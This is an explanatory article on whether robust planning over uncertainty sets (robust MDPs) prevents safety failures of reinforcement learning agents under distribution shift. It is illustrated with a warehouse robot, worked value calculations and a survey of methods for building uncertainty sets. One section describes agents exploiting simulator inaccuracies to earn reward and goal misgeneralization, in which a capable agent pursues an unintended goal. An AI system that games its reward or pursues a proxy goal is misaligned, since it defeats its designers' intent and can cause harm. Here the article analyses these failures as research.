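# Does robust planning over uncertainty sets prevent safety failures of reinforcement learning agents under distribution shift?

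## The failures in question and the claim made for robust planning

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. An agent (a program that picks actions) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Engineers usually do most of the training in a simulator, because a real robot is slow, breaks, and can hurt people while it is still learning. They then deploy the finished agent elsewhere. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment conditions, and an agent that did well before the shift may do badly after it. One proposed remedy is robust planning, in which the designer specifies a set of models of how the world might respond and looks for the behaviour whose worst result over that set is as good as possible.

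### A warehouse robot as a Markov decision process

A wheeled robot carries bins from warehouse shelves to a packing station. The standard model of its task is a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is what the model records about the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, speed and load and the station's location. The actions are the speed and steering commands. The reward is a number for each step, such as 10 for a delivery and −100 for a collision. The transition kernel, written P, gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

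A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the field, writes R(π, P) for the expected return. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, it is

$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

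With γ = 0.99, a delivery a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as a delivery now. The expectation averages over everything that might happen when the robot follows π and the world follows P. The return depends on both π and P, so a policy with an excellent return under one kernel can have a terrible return under another.

The simulator supplies the nominal model, the best guess at P, which is always somewhat wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons. Simulators treat robot frames as rigid when real ones bend. They mostly leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so real motors deliver less torque than simulated ones. Friction is hard to measure and changes over time, parts wear, and simulated people follow simple scripts. The survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments,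 from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's returns in them. Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but nobody needs to if the policy tolerates what remains of it. Robust planning tries to find such a policy.

Training can also make a modelling error matter more than its size would suggest, because the learning algorithm searches for anything that earns reward in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can score very well in simulation purely by exploiting inaccuracies and odd corner cases. If the simulated tyres grip too well at high speed, the robot will learn to corner at high speed, where the model is wrong.

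### Where a shift can enter

Changes in friction and battery voltage alter how the environment responds to an action. Other shifts leave that response unchanged but still lead to bad results. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, classifies shifts by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The table applies this classification to the warehouse.

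| Point of entry | What changes | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The world's response to the same action in the same state | The floor is wet, or the bins are heavier |
| Observation | The information that reaches the policy | Dust on the scanner distorts its distance readings |
| Action | The command that the motors carry out | A worn motor delivers 80% of the commanded torque |
| Delay | The timing of sensing or acting | The brakes engage a fifth of a second late |
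| Reward or cost | The feedback used to train the agent or to judge its safety | A faulty bumper switch misses light collisions |
| Meaning of the scene | The look of things that matter to the task, or how they relate | Staff move the packing station or repaint its sign |

A classical robust MDP models uncertainty only in the dynamics row. Some of the other rows can be reformulated to fit there. A weak motor changes the probability of the next state given the command, so the designer can treat it as another transition kernel. A late brake also fits if the state includes the last few commands. Dust on the scanner is harder to fit because it breaks the assumption that the policy has access to the true state, while leaving the robot's movement unchanged.

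Real projects face problems from several rows of the table at once. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which reports on a robot hand that grasps with controlled force, lists noisy perception and unmodelled motor behaviour among the differences between its simulator and the hardware. The project randomized key physical properties during training, but the paper warns that the hand may still encounter materials, shapes, masses or frictions absent from training.

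### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot skids into a shelf. It was heading for the right place but lacked the skill to get there under the new conditions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this capability misgeneralization, meaning that the policy acts incompetently outside its training conditions.

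Now suppose that in every training layout the packing station stood at the far end of an aisle, and that staff later move it to the middle. The robot steers around pallets and people as well as ever, but it passes the station and leaves the bin at the end of the aisle. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same pattern in simple video games. "Goal" here describes behaviour. The definition in Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), *Goal Misgeneralization*, does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire it. It does require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which separates this failure from incompetence. The reward can be correct throughout.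 In the warehouse, the designer rewarded only deliveries to the station, but in the training layouts going to the end of the aisle earned the same reward as going to the station.

Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than acting incompetently, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states while an incompetent one only causes accidents. The reverse is probably true for a warehouse robot, because a skid can break someone's leg while a misplaced bin is a nuisance. The argument becomes stronger as agents become more capable.

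The distinction matters for planning because the same fix can reduce one failure and worsen the other. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with learned models of transitions and reward. Improving the transition model should reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can do more harm because the agent plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that safe generalization needs both the ability and the intended goal, while a robust MDP is designed to handle uncertainty about transitions.

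### The robust objective

An ordinary planner takes the nominal model and finds the policy with the highest return under it. A robust planner starts from an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of kernels that the designer regards as possible. A simple choice is every kernel whose probabilities all lie within some distance ε of the nominal ones, and ε is then the radius of the set. The planner solves

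$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P).$$

A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return under any kernel in the set. Robust planning chooses the policy with the highest robust value. The literature often describes this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent, "Nature", then picks the kernel in the set that is worst for that policy. The opponent is a computational device, so the calculation makes sense even if nothing in the warehouse is hostile.

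A small example shows the effect of changing the objective. The robot can take a corner fast or slowly. A fast delivery has a return of 10. A slow one arrives about fifty steps later, so discounting reduces its return to 6. The robot slips with probability p at full speed and a tenth as often at low speed, and any slip causes a collision, with a return of −100. The expected return is then 10 − 110p for the fast policy and 6 − 10.6p for the slow one.

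In the simulator p is 2%, so fast driving earns 7.80 and slow driving 5.79, and the ordinary planner drives fast. Suppose the designer thinks p on the real floor could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. At 10% the fast policy earns −1 and the slow one 4.94, so the robust planner drives slowly. If the simulator was right, driving slowly loses about two points per delivery. The choice also depends heavily on the upper limit the designer sets for p. The two policies break even at about 4%, so with a limit of 3% the robust planner would drive fast too.

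### Where the method came from

Robust planning is older than most of reinforcement learning, and it began with a different concern. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, took up the problem in an MIT technical report. Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs to Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, who gave both a max-min version and a Bayesian version, which puts a probability distribution over the possible kernels. The early max-min work confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. According to Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, Satia and Lave and several of their successors did not explain how to construct that region, and solving the resulting problem took at least ten times as much work as solving an ordinary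 MDP.

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) largely removed both difficulties. They built the sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that, for suitable sets, a robust version of the usual step-by-step recursion takes little more computation than the original. They were concerned about estimation error. Iyengar complained that people who use MDPs typically estimate the transition probabilities from historical data and then compute the optimal policy as if the estimate were exact, even though that policy can be quite sensitive to small errors in the estimate. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty.

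Protection against distribution shift requires more than this. With estimation error, the data come from one fixed true kernel, and more data shrink the set around it. Under a shift, the agent works in a different environment from the one that produced the data. More simulated driving, for example, cannot show how slippery the real floor will be in December. The max-min calculation is the same in both cases, but under a shift the reason for believing that the true kernel lies in the set has to come from something other than those data.

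### The case for planning against the worst model

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that keeps a cost below some limit in the simulator may exceed that limit after deployment. If the policy respects the limit under every kernel in a set, and the real kernel is in the set, it will respect the limit in reality. This reasoning underlies the safety claim and has made the worst-case criterion a standard tool. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of two criteria in common use, alongside explicit constraints on the agent's actions or outcomes.

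The robust value is a minimum over the set, so the return under any kernel in the set is at least that high. In the example, the slow policy earns at least 4.94 on every floor with a slip probability of up to 10%. A certificate is a proved bound, like this one, that holds for every model in a stated set. Grand-Clément notes that when the designer builds the set from random data, the bound holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. A thousand successful runs in one simulator provide no comparable guarantee for any other environment.

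The assumption behind the bound is also explicit. A safety engineer can dispute the claim that the slip probability is at most 10%, or test it in an afternoon by wetting the floor and driving over it. A policy trained in the ordinary way also depends on assumptions about the floor, but they are in the simulator's settings, where few people will look for them.

The designer also does not have to say how likely each model is. The Bayesian alternative needs a full prior distribution over kernels, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, considered it hard to apply for that reason. Domain randomization, a common method that trains on simulators with randomly drawn parameters, also depends on such weights, because it maximizes the average return over the draws. Suppose nine simulated floors in ten have a slip probability of 2% and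 the tenth has 10%. Fast driving then averages 6.92 and slow driving 5.70, so domain randomization selects the fast policy, even though its return on the slick floor is −1. That choice is reasonable for someone who trusts the weights, but engineers often set them arbitrarily.

There are four objections to this. First, real conditions may fall outside the set, as when the designer allowed for a wet floor but someone spills oil. Second, the state space may omit something that matters, such as a person hidden behind a shelf. Third, the agent may have learned the wrong goal, in which case a robot that copes with every floor in the set will still carry its bins to the wrong end of the aisle. Fourth, the certificate may create false confidence if a manager takes "worst case" to mean the worst that can happen, rather than the worst within a set that somebody chose.

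## Computing a robust policy and what its guarantee says

The corner example had one uncertain number and two policies, so one line of arithmetic was enough to find the policy with the better worst case. Realistic problems are far larger. A problem with 1,000 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state, and each assignment has its own worst kernel. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an ordinary MDP, avoids searching through every assignment by calculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. It also works for a robust MDP if the uncertainty set has a suitable shape.

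### The robust Bellman equation

Write v(s) for the best expected return available from state s. In an ordinary MDP with kernel P, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

The bracket is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of continuing from state s′, if the robot lands there. The sum averages the bracket over the possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action.

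Now replace P with a set of kernels. Rectangularity is the assumption that Nature can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state and action. In the state-action version, the designer gives every pair (s, a) its own set 𝒫ₛₐ of next-state probabilities, and the uncertainty set contains every kernel that takes one member from each. Whatever Nature picks for one pair leaves its options at all the others unchanged. Nature also never has to trade one state off against another, because lowering the value of any state can only lower the values of the states that lead to it. The minimum over whole kernels therefore splits into one small minimum per pair:

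$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. The minimum is inside the maximum, so Nature observes the action before choosing the probabilities, as Ou and Bi (2024) describe in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*.

### A ledge and a corridor

Suppose the robot stands at a junction with two routes to the packing station. The ledge is quick, but the robot may fall off it. The corridor is slower, and its worst outcome is a late delivery. Each outcome ends the task, so the calculation needs no later values.

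| Route | Outcomes in the nominal model | Nominal value | Value if Nature may move 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Arrive (+10), probability 0.98; fall (−100), 0.02 | 7.80 | 2.30 |
| Corridor | Arrive (+6), probability 0.99; late (0), 0.01 | 5.94 | 5.64 |

In the last column, up to 0.05 of probability can shift among the outcomes listed for each route. In the worst case on the ledge, all of it shifts from arriving to falling, which gives 0.93 × 10 − 0.07 × 100 = 2.3. In the worst case in the corridor, it all shifts from arriving to being late, which gives 0.94 × 6 = 5.64. The robust planner therefore takes the corridor, while the ordinary planner takes the ledge.

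Each route's worst-case value falls by the radius multiplied by the gap between its best and worst outcomes. That gap is 110 on the ledge and 6 in the corridor, so at radius δ the values are 7.8 − 110δ and 5.94 − 6δ. They are equal at δ = 1.86/104, or about 0.018, and the corridor is better at any larger radius. A designer who thinks the chance of a fall might be 4% instead of 2% needs a radius of at least 0.02, which already favors the corridor.

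The list of outcomes matters as much as the radius. If Nature could also turn a corridor trip into a fall, the corridor's worst case at radius 0.05 would be 0.94 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.64, and the robust planner would choose the ledge again. The example rules this out because the corridor has no edge to fall from. The next section explains how a designer chooses the radius and the list.

### Robust value iteration

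In a larger problem the robust Bellman equation has the unknown values on both sides. Robust value iteration solves it by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any table of values, for instance zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, work out the reward plus discounted value for every possible next state, and find the probabilities in 𝒫ₛₐ that make the average lowest.
3. Give each state the highest of these worst-case averages as its new value.
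4. Repeat until the values barely change, then take as the policy the action that achieved the maximum in each state.

Step 2 is the only addition to the ordinary algorithm, and it takes little computation for common uncertainty sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a short procedure for sets based on the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the probabilities. Moving 0.05 from one outcome to another is an L1 distance of 0.10, since two probabilities change. The procedure sorts the next states by value, adds half the permitted distance to the probability of the worst one, and takes the same total amount from the probabilities of the best ones, as in the ledge example.

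Adding a loading dock one step before the junction shows how values spread between states. The robot drives from the dock to the junction with probability 0.99 and otherwise stalls, which ends the task with a return of 0. Nature may again move 0.05 of the probability, which lowers the chance of reaching the junction to 0.94, and γ is 0.99. The first sweep gives the junction 5.64 and leaves the dock at 0, because the junction's old value was 0. The second sweep gives the dock 0.94 × 0.99 × 5.64, or about 5.25. The third sweep changes neither value, so the computation stops.

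Most problems contain loops, and the values then never settle exactly. They do converge, for a reason that takes only a few lines to prove. Let T stand for one sweep, so that Tv is the new table computed from the old table v. Take two tables v and w that differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed action and fixed probabilities, the two averages differ by at most γd, because averaging cannot enlarge the biggest gap and discounting shrinks it. If every candidate in a minimum shifts by at most γd, the minimum shifts by at most γd, and the same goes for the maximum over actions. Hence

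$$\lVert Tv - Tw \rVert_\infty \le \gamma\, \lVert v - w \rVert_\infty,$$

where the norm is the largest difference over all states. A map with this property is a contraction. By the Banach fixed-point theorem it has exactly one table that it leaves unchanged, and repeated sweeps approach that table from any starting point. The error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per sweep.

Grand-Clément's rule is to stop once no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a sweep, which guarantees that every value is within ε of the exact one. If γ is 0.99 and the first sweep changes no value by more than 100, reaching ε = 0.01 takes at most 1,382 sweeps. The resulting policy's worst-case return can still fall short of the optimum by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 here. Getting that return within 0.01 of the optimum takes at most 1,911 sweeps.

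An alternative is robust policy iteration, which computes the worst-case values of the current policy, switches to better actions wherever they exist, and repeats until none do. Each round takes more computation because finding a policy's worst case means solving another MDP, in which Nature makes the choices.

### What the guarantee says

Let π be the policy the algorithm returns and s₀ the state it starts from, and write v^π(s₀) for its robust value. Then

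$$R(\pi, P) \ \ge\ \min_{P' \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P') \ =\ v^{\pi}(s_0) \qquad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

As in the corner example, the policy's return under every kernel in the set is at least its robust value. If the real corridor belongs to the set, the robot earns at least 5.64 on average. Rectangularity ensures that the value the algorithm computes equals the policy's minimum return over the set.

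The return R is an expectation, so the guarantee applies to the average over many runs, not to any single run. An agent can have a robust value of 2.3 on the ledge and still fall in seven trips out of a hundred. Anyone who wants a limit on falls has to specify it separately.

The guarantee also depends on the true kernel being in the set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build the set from recorded transitions so that it contains the true kernel with a probability chosen in advance.

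Checking such a guarantee is much easier than producing it. Grand-Clément shows that v^π is the largest table in which no state's entry exceeds its own worst-case one-step average under π. Any table that passes this test in every state is therefore a valid lower bound on v^π. For example, a table with 5.6 at the junction and 5.2 at the dock has worst-case one-step averages of 5.64 and 5.21. Neither entry exceeds its average, so both are proved lower bounds. An inspector can run this check without trusting the program that found the policy.

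The robust planner does, in a sense, plan with one pessimistic simulator. Grand-Clément proves that, for the sets considered here, there is a single worst kernel for which the robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy. At the junction, this kernel gives a 7% chance of falling and a 6% chance of being late. An engineer could have written it down in advance, because falling is obviously the bad outcome. In a large problem, though, which next state is worst depends on how well the robot can recover from each of them, which nobody knows before solving for the values. Robust value iteration finds the pessimistic model and the policy together.

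### Why the set has to be rectangular

Uncertainty about one state is often linked to uncertainty about another. Suppose a warehouse floor tilts slightly to the left or right, but we don't know which, and a robot must cross two ledges, the first open on the left and the second open on the right. If the floor tilts left, the robot has a 7% chance of falling from the first ledge and no chance of falling from the second. If it tilts right, these figures are reversed. The chance of a fall is therefore 7% in both cases. A rectangular set allows the tilt to vary independently at each ledge, so it also includes a floor that tilts left at the first ledge and right at the second, where the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.93², or 13.5%.

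The resulting bound is still valid, since the rectangular set contains both real possibilities, but it is too pessimistic, so the robot may refuse a route that is safe enough. Planners accept this because planning with non-rectangular sets is usually intractable. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets are NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm solves all of them unless P = NP. Ou and Bi also credit an earlier, 2001 proof by Bagnell and colleagues.

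Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Grand-Clément presents a proof using a robot with no choices to make. The robot moves along one-way lanes between n waypoints and earns 1 each time it is at the depot, where it starts. Nature sets the probability of each lane, but the probabilities entering each waypoint must add up to 1, as those leaving it do. This rule ties the states together, so the set is not rectangular. To minimize the return, Nature must keep the robot away from the depot for as long as possible. Under the rule, the average time between visits cannot exceed n steps. The return can fall to its theoretical minimum of 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the lanes allow a tour that passes through every waypoint exactly once before returning to the depot. Deciding whether a map allows such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which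 is NP-hard, and a fast method for finding worst cases would also solve that problem quickly.

This would be easy to miss in practice, because robust value iteration also converges when the uncertainty set is not rectangular; the contraction argument above does not depend on rectangularity. But each sweep takes the minimum separately at each state, so the algorithm effectively solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set. On the tilted floor it would report the 13.5% figure, and nothing in the output would show that the figure was computed for an impossible floor.

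*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that, in general, using a different fixed-point equation cannot avoid this. Whether a policy's worst case solves such an equation for every choice of rewards depends on whether a single kernel in the set can be worst at all states at once, whatever the values of the next states. In general, only rectangular sets have this property. Some other sets work if the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. The ledge example as written does not meet this condition, because a fall and an arrival give different rewards. Even when the condition holds, the paper proves that some rectangular set gives the same worst-case value for every policy. It adds that designers who need linked states can still use approximation methods, or algorithms for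 sets with special structure.

Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 extend the result from evaluating policies to finding them. They also show that a compact convex uncertainty set must be rectangular if every choice of rewards and discount factor is to have a single policy that is best from every starting distribution. If the set is not rectangular, the best action at the junction could depend on where the robot might have started its shift.

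Rectangularity has a stronger and a weaker form, and the choice between them can change the robust value drastically. In a version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, the robot stands before two doors on every second step. One leads to a delivery worth 1 and the other to an empty room, and the robot does not know which is which. The stronger form, state-action rectangularity, lets Nature set the result of each door separately, so in the worst case both lead to the empty room and the robust value is 0. The weaker form, state rectangularity, lets Nature choose separately for each state but keeps the two doors linked, so one of them always leads to the delivery. The robot then does best by choosing a door at random each time, and with γ = 0.99 its robust value is about 24.9.

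If the good door never changes, a robot with a memory can do even better. It tries one door, sees the result, and picks the right door from then on, for a worst-case return of about 49.3. State-action rectangular planning cannot find this strategy, because in its model a good result at one door gives no information about the other. This kind of planning always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and has no memory. Such a policy is simple to store and inspect, but the drawback is that learning which environment the robot is in adds nothing to the return the planner computes.

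### The cost of an exact solution

Exact computation has become well understood for the rectangular class, and much of the progress came in 2026. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor when linear inequalities describe each 𝒫ₛₐ. Strongly polynomial time is a stronger property because the number of arithmetic steps depends on the size of the problem but not on how many digits its numbers have. Ye had already proved that ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor can be solved in strongly polynomial time.

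*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026) extends this result to uncertainty sets that limit how much each probability can change. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, May 2026) adds the L1 distance and proves hardness results for some other $L_p$ distances. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, October 2026) adds general intervals and Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move between outcomes.

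Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs directly, but the linear program for robust MDPs in Grand-Clément's notes has a set of variables for every deterministic policy. A problem with 1,000 states and four actions would need at least 4¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. Zhong and Ye also give a linear program whose size is polynomial when the discount factor is fixed, so robustness is no longer a serious computational obstacle for a problem that fits in a table. The table itself can still be too large, since ten sensor readings with twenty levels each give about ten trillion states.

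### When a neural network replaces the table

Deep reinforcement learning handles large state spaces by training a neural network to estimate the values. The network has far fewer parameters than there are states, and it generalizes from visited states to the rest. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the convergence of exact Bellman updates to justify approximating the fixed point this way. This justification is only partial because the contraction argument assumes that each state receives its correct new value. A network receives corrections only at sampled states, and fitting those can make its estimates worse at other states, so an update followed by a fit need not be a contraction.

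Robust methods that learn from samples can still have guarantees. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) uses the contraction property to analyse robust methods that estimate each update from random transitions, and derives bounds on how much data they need. These bounds are conditional and concern the accuracy of learning, whereas an exact solution gives a lower bound on the return under every kernel in the set.

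The inner minimum also becomes approximate. In a table, the algorithm can find the worst probabilities exactly by sorting the next states. A deep learning system usually has only a simulator that produces samples from the nominal model. One option is to try some kernels and take the worst, but an incomplete search makes the policy look safer than it is. If the search on the ledge tries fall probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5% when the set goes up to 7%, it gives a worst-case value of 4.5 instead of 2.3.

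For sets based on φ-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) rewrites the minimum over distributions as an equivalent optimization, called the dual, which needs only nominal samples. A second learned function supplies the dual's solution at each state and action. With exact averages, a poor solution to the dual would make the computed value too cautious. But the method estimates the averages from data, and the values being averaged are also estimates, so the result can be too high or too low.

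That paper does prove learning guarantees when the robust BE dimension, a measure of the problem's complexity, is low. An engineer probably can't apply the theorem to a particular robot, because there is no routine way to measure this dimension for a large network. The paper also bounds the average error of its approximate update. A certificate needs a bound in every state, because the average error can be small even when the error in a rare state is large, and rare states are often the dangerous ones.

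If each update is still wrong by at most e in every state, the final values can be wrong by as much as e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per update can grow to 10, which is more than the corridor's entire value. An engineer who knew e could subtract that margin and still have a proved bound, but the bound would be useless in this case, and with a deep network e is usually unknown.

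The resulting policy may still cope with slippery floors much better than a policy trained in the ordinary way, and engineers can test whether it does, but it no longer comes with a proof. The one-sweep check described earlier could in principle restore the proof, since a valid lower bound may come from any source, including a neural network. The check has to succeed in every state, though, and ten trillion states are too many to check one by one. A proof would need to cover whole regions of states together, with a worst-case calculation that holds throughout each region.

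## Choosing the uncertainty set

A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the real kernel, but it lowers the robust value and can keep the robot from doing useful work. The designer has to decide how much probability Nature may move and to which outcomes.

### Sets built from recorded transitions

The most common method starts from counts. Engineers record N(s, a) uses of action a in state s, take the observed frequencies as the nominal probabilities, and look for a radius large enough to contain the true ones. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, derive a standard radius from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For a problem with S states and A actions, it is

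$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{\alpha}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − α, the true probabilities at every state and action lie within this L1 distance of the observed frequencies. For one state and action, the chance that the frequencies are off by ε or more is at most 2^S · exp(−Nε²/2). Setting this bound equal to α/(SA) and solving for ε gives the radius. There are SA state-action pairs, so the chance that the frequencies are off by more than the radius for any pair is at most α.

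Suppose the model of the ledge and the corridor has five states and two actions, and α is 5%. Engineers have recorded 1,000 crossings of each route, with 20 falls on the ledge and 10 late arrivals in the corridor. The radius is √(0.002 × ln 6,400), or about 0.132. Up to 0.066 of probability can then move between outcomes, since the L1 distance counts each move twice. If it moves only among the outcomes listed for each route, the worst-case values are 0.52 for the ledge and 5.54 for the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor. If falls and late arrivals stayed as frequent, engineers would need about 13,700 crossings of each route before the ledge had the higher worst-case value.

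*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes an alternative that puts an exact binomial confidence interval around each probability. This interval is tighter when an outcome is rare. With 99.5% confidence for each route, the 1,000 crossings give upper bounds of 3.4% on the chance of a fall and 2.1% on the chance of a late arrival. The worst-case values are then 6.2 for the ledge and 5.9 for the corridor, so the robot takes the ledge. The data and confidence level are the same as before, so the robot changes route only because the first inequality is looser.

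The L1 bound gets much looser in large problems because of the factor 2^S. With 1,000 states, four actions and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the radius is 1.19, and the maximum distance between any two distributions is 2. For pairs with no data, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* lets Nature choose any transition probabilities, so a robust planner will usually avoid untried actions.

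Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, start from a prior distribution over kernels and update it with the data. They draw samples from the updated distribution and use as the uncertainty set the smallest ball around its mean that contains the required share of them. The guarantee depends on the prior. In an inventory problem where the prior captured knowledge about demand, these sets gave much tighter bounds than the L1 formula. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark, they used an uninformative prior and the improvement was slight.

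They also argue that a confidence region guarantees more than safety requires. It gives valid lower bounds for every policy and every value table at once, while the designer needs a valid bound only for the policy that will run. Their second algorithm, RSVF, therefore alternates between solving the robust MDP and fitting the smallest set that is safe for the value tables found so far. The fitted set may leave out the true kernel, but with the stated probability, the computed value is still a lower bound on the true return.

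Petrik and Russell tested this at 95% confidence, where a set of the ideal size should overestimate the value in about 5% of data sets. In a one-step problem, the L1 and Bayesian sets never overestimated it, which means they were larger than necessary, while RSVF achieved the intended 5%. On RiverSwim, no robust method overestimated the value, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. RSVF may fail to terminate, in which case the designer can use the Bayesian sets instead.

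### Simulator data and the real floor

All these results assume that the transitions come from the environment in which the policy will run. If they come from a simulator, the set covers only the error in estimating the simulator. Ten million simulated crossings of each route would cut the L1 radius to 0.0013, so the probability of any outcome could differ from its estimate by less than 0.0007. If the chance of a fall is 2% in the simulator and 7% on the real ledge, this set almost certainly excludes the real chance, and further simulation will only shrink the set around 2%.

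*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that the radius of the uncertainty set depends on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation error or from a model that is wrong at deployment. The theory for estimation error is well developed. For example, *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves guarantees for sets centred on observed frequencies, both for a fixed amount of data and as that amount grows.

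Papers on the second case usually take the radius as given. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) centres its set on a simulator because simulators differ from real life, but the radius is an input to the method. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) calls the radius a "robustness budget". The model mismatch experiments in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) give the planner one slip probability and the test environment another, with a radius large enough to contain the true model. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but the experimenters could choose such a radius because they had set the true slip probability themselves, and nobody can look up that probability for a real warehouse.

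The radius for a shift must therefore come from real measurements or judgement. Suppose engineers drive the real ledge 400 times and record 16 falls. The upper binomial limit on the chance of a fall, at 99.5% confidence, is about 7.2%. A set centred on the simulator's 2% must then let Nature move 0.052 of probability, close to the 0.05 in the earlier example. Such trials are expensive when every fall breaks a robot, so a sensible team would use a low ledge or a padded dummy. The trials also measure the floor only as it was that week, so a limit for December needs either a winter trial or someone's estimate of how much worse the floor gets.

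The estimate often doesn't have to be precise. In this example, the planner switches to the corridor once Nature can move about 0.018 of probability, which corresponds to a 3.8% chance of falling from the ledge. The designer can compute this threshold first and then ask the people who maintain the floor whether 3.8% is plausible. If they think it is, the exact radius doesn't affect the route, although it still changes the guaranteed return.

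### Ranges of physical parameters

People can usually judge physical quantities better than thousands of transition probabilities. An engineer who knows that the bins weigh between 5 and 40 kilograms, for instance, can run the simulator across that range. Each setting produces one kernel, and together the kernels form the set. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* for the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, drawing 15 pole lengths from a normal distribution centred on the nominal length of 0.75. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* builds its sets from mixtures of several such kernels, so the set grows as the kernels differ more.

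This method avoids many kernels that no real floor or pole could produce, but it can miss extreme conditions. Fifteen independent draws have a 46% chance of including none of the longest 5% of poles, so a designer who knows the limits should add them by hand. Any error that all the simulations share, such as a battery whose voltage never drops under load, also remains in every kernel.

The designer can also treat well-understood parts of the system as certain. For a program that buys, stores and sells energy, Petrik and colleagues trusted their model of the battery and treated only the price changes as uncertain. They then had to estimate transitions between ten price levels instead of the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs.

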